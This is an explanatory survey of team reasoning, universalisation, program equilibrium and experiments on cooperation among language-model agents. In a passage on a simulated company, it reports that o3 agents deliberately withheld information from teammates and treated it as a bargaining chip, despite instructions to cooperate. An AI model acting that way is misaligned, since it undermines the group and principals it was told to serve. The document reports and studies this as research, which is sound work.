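Ken Binmore objects that cooperating in a true Prisoner's Dilemma comes from "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs represent everything the players want, a rational player defects, and someone who cooperates must have had different payoffs. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs in the table represent what each player wants when acting as an individual. A player who acts as a member of a team has a different objective, and team reasoning is instrumental reasoning about how to achieve it, just as Binmore requires.

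Colman and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Payoffs in the strict sense of utility theory already include any concern a player has for others, so it is unclear what the team's payoffs could add. But they also note that more concern for others would not explain why players choose High, since it only scales up the payoffs in the matching game. An engineer can avoid the dispute about what payoffs mean, since the payoffs and the decision procedure are separate parts of the design. The table above shows that changing only the payoffs isn't enough.

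### When the other agent may not be on the team

An agent may meet partners that maximise their own payoffs. Bacharach therefore considered a case in which each agent independently reasons as a team member with probability ω. Team members know ω, but not whether the other agent is one too. They look for the plan that gives the highest expected group payoff if members follow it and everyone else acts individually.

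In the dilemma game, agents outside the team defect. If the plan is for members to cooperate, the group payoff depends on how many agents turn out to be members.

| Members | Probability | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | ω² | 6 |
| One agent | 2ω(1 − ω) | 1 |
| Neither agent | (1 − ω)² | 2 |

The expected group payoff is

6ω² + 2ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = 6ω² − 2ω + 2

If the plan is for members to defect, everyone defects and the group payoff is 2. Cooperating is therefore the better plan when 6ω² > 2ω, that is, when ω is above 1/3. A plan for only one particular agent to cooperate has an expected payoff of 2 − ω, so it is never the best.

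This calculation assesses the plan before anyone knows who is on the team. An agent that already knows it is a member might count only the cases in which it is one. If members cooperate, it can expect a group payoff of 6 with probability ω and 1 otherwise, which averages more than 2 when ω is above 1/5. This threshold is lower because it leaves out the cases in which only the other agent is a member and so cooperates alone. A designer who writes one program for all the members should use 1/3, because those cases will occur too.

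An agent with equal concern needs some confidence about what the other agent will do before it cooperates, while a team reasoner needs an estimate of how the other agent reasons and works out the action from that. Bacharach suggested that people who come to see a situation as a shared problem also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This psychological hypothesis gives a designer little help, but a designer might estimate ω from the share of agents in a setting that run the same software.

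The matching game is harder to analyse because individual rationality doesn't determine what agents outside the team will do. If these agents choose at random, High is always the members' best plan. Even if they always choose Low, High is the best plan when ω exceeds two thirds.

### Two equally good plans

In the two-task game, the group payoff is highest, at 14, when the agents divide the tasks, but they can do so in two ways. Because no combination is uniquely best, the fourth premise of the team-reasoning argument is false and the argument yields no conclusion. Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do in such cases. A social law based on serial numbers would determine which agent does which task, provided that both agents know the law.

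Agents with nothing to tell them apart can't follow a plan that gives them different parts, but they can all follow the same random plan. If each chooses task A with probability p, the expected group payoff is

10p² + 28p(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)²

This is highest, at about 11.1, when p is 5/7, which was also the unstable equilibrium under difference rewards. Here it is the best plan for a team of identical agents, and they have no reason to depart from it.

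The best plan changes when agents are unsure who belongs to the team. Suppose ω is one half and agents outside the team always take A. The best random plan is for members to take B with probability 4/7, to make up for the outside agents, which never take B. If a member knows that its partner is outside the team, the difficulty disappears, because the partner will take A and the member can contribute most by taking B.

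### Where teams come from

For Bacharach, whether an agent identifies with a group depends on how it frames the situation, meaning which concepts it uses to think about it. He compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. In the dilemma game, someone who compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection sees a shared problem, while someone who notices that a player can gain by double-crossing the other sees a contest. Bacharach expected the matching game to prompt players to think in terms of "we" fairly reliably, and the dilemma game less so. People don't choose how a situation strikes them, so his theory does not imply that they ought to identify with any group.

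Bacharach thought this explained why some people cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and others don't. When people play it once, anonymously and for money, typically 40% to 50% cooperate, according to a 1995 review by David Sally that Gold and Sugden cite. This is weak evidence for framing in particular, because people who differ in how much they care about others could produce the same split.

Sugden puts more weight on reciprocity. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), each person can endorse a principle of acting as a team member, on condition of having assurance that others endorse it too. The principle may look circular because it refers to itself. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries ratify it. A country can ratify the treaty first, but its commitment has no effect until enough others join. Assurance might come from public promises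 or experience. If people in a town usually give directions to strangers who ask, each resident has some reason to expect the practice to continue.

The two approaches can recommend different actions when a team reasoner knows that its partner is selfish. In the two-task game, a team member of the kind Bacharach describes takes task B and leaves its partner the larger payoff, as an agent with equal concern does. Under Sugden's principle, the agent has no reason to act as a team member because it lacks assurance. If it falls back on individual rationality, it takes A, and each agent gets 5. Sugden's condition protects the agent from exploitation but lowers the group payoff by 4. In the dilemma game the two approaches agree, since cooperating with a known defector lowers the group payoff.

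In *Team Reasoning and Intentional Cooperation for Mutual Benefit*, Sugden (2014) has team members pursue common interests instead of maximising a common utility function. Both players gain if they move from Low to High in the matching game, or from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the dilemma game. But if the agents in the two-task game would otherwise both choose A, dividing the tasks leaves one of them with 4 instead of 5. On this version of the theory, that agent seems to have no reason to take task B in a single encounter, even though doing so would raise the total payoff.

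### Level-k reasoning and the experimental evidence

People's behaviour in the matching game can't show that they reason as a team. Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two such games, one in which High paid ten times as much as Low and one in which the ratio was 10 to 9. In each game, 54 of them chose High. Team reasoning predicts this, but so do payoff dominance and level-k reasoning, the method Cui and colleagues used to train agents for Hanabi. A level-1 player assumes that its partner chooses at random. If High pays 2 and Low pays 1, it expects 1 from High and 0.5 from Low, so it chooses High, and players at higher levels do the same.

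Level-k reasoning and team reasoning lead to different choices in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. In the version that Colman and colleagues discuss, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both chase hares. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A level-1 player, who assumes that the other chooses at random, expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from hares, so it chases hares, and players at every higher level do the same. Team reasoning favours the stag, and 79% of the players in a 1998 experiment by Colman and Stirk chose it. This result counts against simple level-k reasoning, but payoff dominance explains it as well as team reasoning does.

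*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments comparing team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes a typical game, similar to Hu and colleagues' game with ten levers. Two players score only if they pick the same option. Four indistinguishable options pay 10 each, and a fifth pays 9. Level-k players choose a 10. Team reasoners choose the 9, because players choosing at random among the 10s would match only one time in four.

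In Amsterdam, large majorities picked the 9. In Nottingham, people chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that the other games in each session caused the difference. In Amsterdam, the focal points in those games were the odd ones out, which may have led people to see an unattractive option as one they could coordinate on.

Colman and colleagues tested four theories on 68 people, who each played 12 games with three or four actions. The theories were level-1 reasoning, level-2 reasoning, team reasoning and their own theory of strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player chooses as if the partner could foresee the choice and give the best reply to it. In one game, action A could give the player 3, 1 or 0, action B could give 1, 2 or 3, and action C could give 2, 1 or 2, depending on the partner's choice. B has the highest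 average, so a level-1 player chooses it. The combined payoff is largest, at 7, when both players choose C, so a team reasoner chooses C. A strong Stackelberg reasoner chooses A, because the partner's best reply to it gives the player 3. In this game, 28 people chose B, 25 chose A and 15 chose C.

| Share of choices that fit each theory | Three actions | Four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 37% | 46% |
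| Strong Stackelberg | 31% | 18% |
| Team reasoning | 20% | 27% |
| Level-2 | 11% | 9% |

The figures for three actions are adjusted because two of the theories always predicted the same choice in those games. With four actions, each theory predicted a different choice, so people who chose at random would have matched each theory's prediction 25% of the time. Team reasoning's predictions matched the players' choices barely more often than that. A second experiment with 59 new players gave almost the same results.

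Faillo and colleagues think that these games may have been too hard for the players. Level-1 reasoning needs no thought about the partner's position, and people may resort to it when a table is hard to understand. Colman and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this, because avoiding any action that might pay nothing would have produced the level-1 choice 47% of the time. Also, 79% of their players reported using more than one way of reasoning within a single game.

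Faillo and colleagues used 18 simpler games with 126 students in Trento. In each game, two players saw three circles and earned money only if they picked the same one. In one game, the circles paid the two players €10 and €9, €9 and €10, or €8 and €7. If the players choose between the first two circles and can't tell which one the other will pick, they match half the time and together earn €9.50 on average. If both pick the third circle, they are certain to earn €15 together, yet only 1.6% chose it.

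The same students often behaved like team reasoners in other games. In the nine games where team reasoning and level-k made opposite predictions, the share of students who chose the team's best circle ranged from 1.6% to 88.9%. More students chose it when it paid both players equally, and fewer did when each of the other circles, considered alone, would have been better for both players. In two games where every circle paid the players unequally, 69% chose the team's best circle when it was the least unequal of the three, and 20% chose it when it was the most unequal.

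Earlier experiments by Crawford and colleagues, which marked the third option with its own colour, showed a similar pattern. When the other two options paid 10 and 5 or 5 and 10, 83% of players chose a third option that paid 5 to each. But only 7% chose a third option that paid 7 and 5 when the other two paid 6 and 7 or 7 and 6.

Most of the students in Trento behaved like team reasoners in some games and like level-k reasoners in others. The evidence therefore supports the view that people use team reasoning under favourable conditions, but counts against it as a general account of how they coordinate. Its poor record among people is no reason to keep it out of machines. Some players may fail to notice that the least attractive option is the best one they can reach together, but a program can calculate this.

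### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

A sceptic could say that team reasoning assumes what it was meant to prove. Individual rationality does not justify the step from "both-High is best for us" to "I should choose High", and team reasoning simply adopts that step as a rule. On this view, it explains no more than the axiom of payoff dominance did.

Gold and Sugden answer that individual reasoning makes a step of the same kind. Someone who prefers the outcome of going left concludes "I should go left", which assumes that the individual is the unit that acts. If that inference is valid, so is the corresponding one for a group. The reply shows that team reasoning is as coherent as individual reasoning, but not that an agent should think of itself as part of a team. Team reasoning can also recommend cooperation in the dilemma game, which payoff dominance can't do because mutual cooperation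 is not an equilibrium there.

The premises require common knowledge, which is a lot to assume of strangers, but a designer can create it by giving every agent the same procedure. The designer could instead program the agents to choose High, but the general procedure also applies to games the designer did not foresee.

Team reasoning doesn't settle which group an agent should identify with. The philosopher Donald Regan argued that everyone ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, for the good of all. Margaret Gilbert's account suggests that people form a group by openly committing themselves to it. Bacharach gave a psychological explanation of why people identify with groups, but no recommendation. For machines, the designer has to specify the group, such as whether a delivery robot's team is its own firm's fleet or every robot on the road.

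### Building agents that reason this way

Artificial agents have long had some elements of team reasoning. *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (1999) models cooperation in four stages. An agent recognises that cooperation would help, asks others to join, tries to agree on a joint plan with them, and carries out its role. Agents that use team reasoning could skip the negotiation if they all knew the group payoffs and one plan was uniquely best. They might still need a joint intention, as Levesque, Cohen and Nunes defined it in *On Acting Together* (1990), to stay committed to a plan that takes time.

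A program that solves a Dec-POMDP also picks the best joint policy, but the designer does the team reasoning for the agents. Other-play is closer to team reasoning among strangers, and it chooses the 0.9 lever for the same reason that team reasoners choose the 9 in Bardsley and colleagues' game. The shared principles that Hayler and colleagues wrote for language models could give agents the assurance Sugden requires, if each agent knows that the others have the same principles.

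The difficulty of finding the best combination limits these methods. In larger versions of the two-robot box-pushing problem, team reasoners would have to settle for a good plan, and they would need some way to ensure they all settled for the same one.

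## Choosing as if everyone chose the same way

Universalisation is the principle that an agent should choose the action whose result would be best if everyone chose it. This makes the agent's search much easier. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million combinations of actions, but the agent compares only the two in which everyone acts alike. Universalisation solves the matching game, which no amount of concern for others can do, but it fails when a group needs its members to do different things.

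### Kantian equilibrium, mixed utility and superrationality

An individually rational player takes the others' choices as given and looks for its own best action. The economist John Roemer (2018) describes a Kantian player, who instead asks which single action it would most like all the players to take. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone takes the same action, and each player prefers this to everyone taking any other action. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

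Roemer insists that this is not altruism, since each player cooperates because that is the best way to reach its own goal. In a symmetric game, the agents have the same options, and if they swapped actions, they would swap payoffs. Agents that act alike therefore get equal payoffs, so the common action that is best for one is best for all. An agent can find that action without giving any weight to the others' payoffs.

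Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, combine Roemer's question with ordinary self-interest. If an agent plays x and the other plays y, the agent maximises the mixed utility

U(x, y) = (1 − κ)·u(x, y) + κ·u(x, x)

where u(x, y) is its actual payoff, u(x, x) is what it would get if the other copied it, and κ is a number from 0 to 1 that they call the degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is individually rational. An agent with κ = 1 ignores what the other will do, as a Kantian player does. In between, the agent still needs an expectation about the other.

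Superrationality, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, is based on what a player can expect the other to do. If two players reason equally well about the same problem, they should reach the same conclusion, so they need to compare only the outcomes in which they act alike. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) notes that their reasoning can be identical only if the game is symmetric. A superrational player that learns its partner reasons differently loses its reason to cooperate, but a Kantian player does not.

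According to *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021), superrationality, team reasoning and Kantian optimisation have different justifications but lead to the same mathematical definition. But they give the same result only when the best plan assigns everyone the same action, because team reasoning also allows plans that assign people different actions.

### The reference games with the mixed utility

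In the matching game, an agent that chooses High while the other chooses Low gets nothing. It would have got 2 if the other had also chosen High, so its mixed utility is 2κ. The rows below are the agent's actions and the columns are the other's.

| Matching game with mixed utility | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2 | 2κ |
| **Low** | κ | 1 |

High is always the better reply to High, and once κ exceeds 1/2 it is also the better reply to Low, so the agent chooses High whatever it expects the other to do. Weighted concern cannot guarantee this choice, because it only scales up the payoffs. With a smaller κ, the agent still needs less confidence that the other will choose High than a selfish agent does. At κ = 1/4, it should choose High if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 22%, compared with 33% for a selfish agent.

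| Dilemma game with mixed utility | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −3 + 6κ |
| **Defect** | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

An agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator when κ exceeds 1/3, and with a defector when κ exceeds 2/3. Between these values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Above 2/3, the agent cooperates whatever the other agent does.

This makes the agent easy to exploit. An agent with κ = 0.8 cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect, which lowers the group payoff from 2 to 1. An agent with equal concern would defect. The universalising agent also fails the counterfactual test for coordination, because it would act the same way whatever it expected its partner to do. Its action fits its partner's only if the partner follows a similar rule.

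### When the agents need to do different things

In the two-task game, each agent gets 5 if both choose task A and 2 if both choose task B. The best common action is therefore A, which gives a group payoff of 10 and which two selfish agents would have chosen anyway. Universalisation makes A even more attractive. If the other agent chooses A, the advantage of also choosing A rises from 1 to 1 + 2κ.

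Agents can do slightly better if they universalise a lottery instead of an action. The best common lottery is to choose A with probability 5/7, as it is for a team of identical agents, and it averages about 11.1. Alger and Weibull's formulas imply that two agents with the same κ start to randomise once κ exceeds 1/5, and reach the best lottery at κ = 1. But the agents draw separately, so they still choose the same task 59% of the time. Dividing the tasks would give 14. Identical agents can also collide in practice, as when 18 of 30 picked the same branch name.

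A universalising agent (κ = 1) keeps to its lottery even when it knows what its partner will do. If the partner always takes A, an agent with equal concern takes B and the total is 14, while the universalising agent still takes A five times in seven. Alger and Weibull give a starker example, a game in which players who choose the same action get nothing. In a country where everyone always chooses the first action, the inhabitants would rather meet a selfish visitor than a universalising one. The selfish visitor chooses the second action, because matching the inhabitants would give it nothing, but the universalising visitor chooses it only half the time.

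Alger and Weibull's remedy is to give the players roles at random. Suppose a dispatcher gives one robot the number 1 and the other the number 2, with equal chances. Both robots can then follow the rule "take A if your number is 1 and B if it is 2". Each averages 7, and the total is always 14. Permanent labels such as serial numbers would also let the robots split the tasks, but they would disagree about who should take which task, since one would always get 10 and the other 4. They can settle this fairly with a coin toss that both see, where the robot with the lower serial number takes A on heads and B on tails. Without the labels, the coin would not help, because identical robots would respond to it in the same way and choose the same task.

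Even with random roles, the opposite rule, which sends number 1 to B, is just as good. If one robot universalises one rule and its partner universalises the other, they both go to the same task. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that ties like this contradict the premise of superrational reasoning, that those who reason alike reach the same conclusion. The robots therefore still need a convention, or time to create one. For repeated games, Alger and Weibull suggest that players randomise until they happen to choose differently and then alternate. If each robot chose between the tasks with equal probability every day, they would take two days on average to choose differently. After that, both can follow the rule "do what the other did yesterday", which needs no labels.

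### What could justify the principle

Universalisation, as a moral ideal, requires agents to do the right thing whatever others do. This explains why a Kantian agent would cooperate with a known defector, but it gives an engineer little reason to build such an agent. The ideal also doesn't specify how to describe an action. "Take task A" and "take the task that goes with your number" can describe the same behaviour on a given morning, but the total is 10 if everyone follows the first and 14 if everyone follows the second.

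Alger and Weibull offer an evolutionary justification. Suppose nearly everyone in a population plays x, and a few newcomers play y. If newcomers meet one another in a share σ of their encounters and established members in the rest, their average payoff is

(1 − σ)·u(y, x) + σ·u(y, y)

This is the mixed utility with σ in place of κ. If established agents already maximise it, rare newcomers cannot do better by behaving differently.

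Alger and Weibull's theorem makes this precise for agents that meet in pairs, cannot see each other's preferences and do not choose their partners. Agents with κ = σ can resist a small invasion by any type that would behave differently, if they have only one best reply to each strategy they might settle on. If any type can appear, a type that settles on a single strategy is open to invasion when agents with κ = σ would not settle on that strategy.

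The result therefore depends on who meets whom. When agents meet at random, σ is zero and selfishness survives. Between siblings who each take their values from one randomly chosen parent, σ is one half. This would not guarantee cooperation in the dilemma game, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria at κ = 1/2. The theorem could apply to machines if developers kept copying whichever programs earned most and each program often met its own copies. It would not apply if the agents could recognise one another's type.

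Superrationality rests on a different justification, that an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which causal decision theorists reject. A causal reasoner in the dilemma game accepts that its partner may well make the same choice, but it defects because its choice does not cause the partner's and defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the partner does.

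The evidence is strongest for copies of one program. If two copies get the same input and use no randomness, they cannot choose differently, so the only possible totals in the dilemma game are 6 and 2. A designer doesn't need to settle the dispute between the two theories, because writing one program for both agents causes both choices. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses the problem this way, as a choice made by the people who design the policies. Copies of a language model match less reliably because their outputs are partly random. In the Cat and Dog game, telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy made it confident that the two shared a code when they did not.

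*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that are merely similar. It defines b as the probability that if one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. For two agents, this gives the same mixed utility, with b in place of κ. When both agents are defecting, each should therefore switch to cooperating if b is above 2/3.

Agents in larger groups need to be much more similar to one another. Kundu and colleagues prove that in an n-agent equilibrium of this kind, an agent's payoff falls short of the best common result by at most (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) times the range of its possible payoffs. With b = 0.95 and ten agents, the chance that all nine others make the same change is only 63%.

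### Programs that read one another

Agents that can read one another's code don't have to guess how similar they are. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program instead of an action. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. In the dilemma game, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

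Two players who do so get 3 each. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the program-choosing game. This holds even if the players are entirely selfish, and it doesn't depend on evidential reasoning, because changing one's program changes what the other program does.

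Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the two-task game the threat point is 5, because an agent can always take A. A fixed division of the tasks doesn't meet this condition, because the agent sent to B gets only 4.

A shared coin, which Tennenholtz's scheme does not include, would solve this. Suppose two firms submit the same program before the toss. The program checks which player it is acting for, as Tennenholtz's programs can, and uses the coin to decide who takes B. If the other firm's program is different, it takes A. Each firm then expects 7, while a firm that submits a different program gets at most 5. Selfish firms can therefore reach the full combined payoff of 14, where they would otherwise have built robots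 that both took A.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one added space makes two otherwise identical programs fail to match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents programs that instead look for a proof of how the other program will behave. They can cooperate with programs written differently from themselves, but never with one that defects against them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate.

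When DupocBot meets its copy, it seems to need a proof that it cooperates before it can cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb explains how it can cooperate anyway. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" has the form the theorem requires. Critch and colleagues showed that the copies cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues later verified such results with the proof checker Lean.

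A program can simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When the program plays against a copy of itself, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, so every program in the chain cooperates too. At ε = 0.05, the chain is about 20 programs long on average.

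Real agents often know only part of how their partners work. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs spread.

Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. An error rate above 10% would still matter to an agent that cooperates only with programs it believes will cooperate.

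### Language models that universalise

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their partner in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six models always defected at 0% and began always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at 100%.

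The models' written reasoning became more superrational as the score rose, and it hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players. Most models apparently cooperated to serve their own goal, as Roemer's players do. But they often relied on the score when it gave them no evidence about their partner. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores, and Gemini also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

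Prompts can also state the principle directly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested groups of language-model agents that shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, which they could destroy by taking too much. When each agent's memory included a sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups survived four months longer on average. The sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to calculate it. In the fishing scenario of *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), adding this universalisation sentence did not help the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o kept the fish alive without it.

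Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o to apply the principle after a prompt describing the agent as partly Kantian failed to make its choices respond sensibly to payoffs. They fine-tuned the model on 400 worked examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, solved with κ = 0.5. The value of κ that best fitted the model's choices across three kinds of game rose from 0.05 to 0.41, while the value for people was 0.10. The estimate is rough, because κ also rose, to 0.17, in a version trained to be purely selfish.

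One of their games is a better test, because universalisation and simple niceness lead to different actions in it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Each player is equally likely to move first, so if both follow the rule "cooperate when first, defect when second", they average 50 each, more than they would get from mutual cooperation. As second mover, after its partner had cooperated, the original GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of cases and the fine-tuned model in only 32%. When mutual cooperation gave each player 55, making it the best common rule, the fine-tuned model always returned cooperation.

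The training carried over less well to a market in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93. An agent that universalises over the two sellers should move towards 1.93, since that is the best price for both to charge. But when the prompt encouraged competition, the fine-tuned agents often charged slightly less than 1.47. When it encouraged high prices, they charged less than the original model or the selfish version. The lower prices were good for customers, but a seller that maximised the mixed utility and counted only sellers' profits would not have chosen them.

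## What AI agents do when told to serve the group

A designer can tell language-model agents to care about the group's result without changing their payoffs or training them on a principle of choice. If the group then does badly, the agents may have been unwilling to help one another, or willing but unable to work out what to do. These problems have different remedies, but the group's score doesn't show which one occurred.

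### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate the two by simulating a company in which ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with some that no other agent has. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request and send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. It keeps a copy of any piece it sends. Every prompt includes an instruction to maximise the company's overall revenue and cooperate with the others.

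An agent earns $10,000 for submitting a finished task and nothing for sending information. Individual rationality therefore gives it no direct reason either to help or to refuse. Weighted concern favours helping even if the weight is tiny, because helping benefits someone else at no loss to the helper. Team reasoning and universalisation also recommend helping. Since helping doesn't require agents to forgo a gain, the setup tests whether they act on the group's goal at all, rather than whether they cooperate in the strict sense.

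The best policy is easy to find. An agent should request the pieces it lacks from every listed holder, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it can. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling.

The eight models tested were from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The groups' results ranged from 5.8% to 78.9% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Public ratings of the models' general ability explained almost none of the variation, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

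To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the useful requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. A low score here suggests withholding, since agents couldn't fail by forgetting to ask. In the other version, the system answered every request truthfully, so agents couldn't withhold anything. They only had to ask and submit tasks, and a low score suggests incompetence.

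| Share of the ceiling reached | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it, so it did well only when the system made requests on its behalf. The o3 agents did almost perfectly when the system answered requests for them, but no better than before when it made requests for them. Their written reasoning also suggests that they withheld information deliberately. About 39% of their recorded thoughts contained phrases about holding information back or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude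 Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it would have kept a copy after sending it. This reasoning fits the agents' behaviour, though a model's written reasoning may be a rationalisation.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling, like o3, because its score fell to 17% when the system made the requests. But o3-mini had answered 95% of requests when the agents made their own, and almost none of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding. With automated requests, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95%. The system sent requests to all the listed holders in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages. Automating the requests therefore doesn't isolate willingness as well as Yadav and colleagues suggest.

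### What a protocol or a small bonus changes

Yadav and colleagues then tried some simple remedies. One added the best policy to the prompt, in three short instructions about requesting, sending and submitting. Another paid an agent $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. This redesigns the payoffs on a small scale and gives even a selfish agent a reason to help.

| Average number of tasks finished | Original prompt | With protocol | With bonus |
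|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which supports the idea that o3 had been withholding. Yadav and colleagues conclude more generally that protocols help incompetent agents and bonuses help unwilling ones. GPT-5 mini doesn't fit this rule. The automation test suggested that it was withholding, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol may also make agents more willing to share. An agent told to "cooperate" can decide that hard bargaining serves the company, but an agent told to send information to whoever requests it has less room for interpretation.

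A third remedy was to hide from each agent the other agents' revenues, public notices and its own earlier thoughts. GPT-4.1 mini's output doubled, though only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell by 15%, perhaps because its agents had used the public information to coordinate, but the margin of error was wide.

The groups also became less efficient as they grew. With 20 agents, the ceiling rose to about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 293, up from 161 with ten agents, but this was a slightly smaller share of the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than it had with ten agents.

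The simulation leaves out most of what makes teamwork difficult, such as the time and effort communication takes and uncertainty about who knows what. This makes it an easy test, so doing well on it is only weak evidence that a model would work well on a real team. A model that withholds information even under these conditions would be a risky choice for one.

### Searching, building and pooling facts

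Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with newer models on more realistic work. Anthropic tested its own Claude models on tasks that differ in how much the agents depend on one another.

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They had identical prompts, separate computers and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

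This comparison favours the coordinating agents, which processed 27 million tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write), while the independent agents processed 6.5 million. The coordinating agents could also search anywhere, whereas the independent agents had to concentrate on each program's core code. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Coordination did change which flaws the agents found, since the two groups had only 12 in common. The coordinating agents built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw, and searched where they expected to find the most. A designer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods.

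This task requires little coordination, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Building a program together is harder, as Carlini's agents found when they reached the Linux kernel. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. To change the shared code, an agent had to propose the change and get it merged into the main version.

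Agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their proposed changes. In groups of 80, they made 876 and 980 proposals respectively, and abandoned many after they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

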